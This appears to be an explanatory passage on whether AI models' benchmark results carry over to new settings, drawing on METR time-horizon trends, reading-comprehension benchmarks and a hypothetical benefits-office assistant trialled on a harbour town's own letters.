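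Past transfer is some evidence of future transfer. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and image classifiers kept their ranking when they were tested on new photographs. Some predictions that progress wouldn't carry over have also done badly. In a discussion on the news site Transformer, one commenter recalls critics who expected METR's trend in time horizons not to extend beyond software, and thinks METR's later study of other fields probably proved them wrong. Someone who refused to infer anything from past success could never use a model, since every new letter differs a little from the old ones.

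On the other side, *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that someone looking at benchmark trends in 2013 might have predicted speech recognition scores for 2015, but couldn't have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model may misunderstand concepts in ways that an exam can't detect, which explains how this could happen.

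The vendor's argument is much stronger if the vendor can explain the nine successes and show that the explanation also applies to the tenth town. If the assistant did well because its search tool found the right national regulation, then a town with the same regulations and similar letters has good reason to expect the same result. The harbour town has less reason, because success on seasonal workers' letters may depend on how the assistant adds up irregular income, which the other towns hardly tested. The harbour town can check by trying the assistant on 40 of its own letters. If the assistant's true success rate there is 69 percent, that trial would usually be enough to rule out the 92 percent that the benefits office measured.
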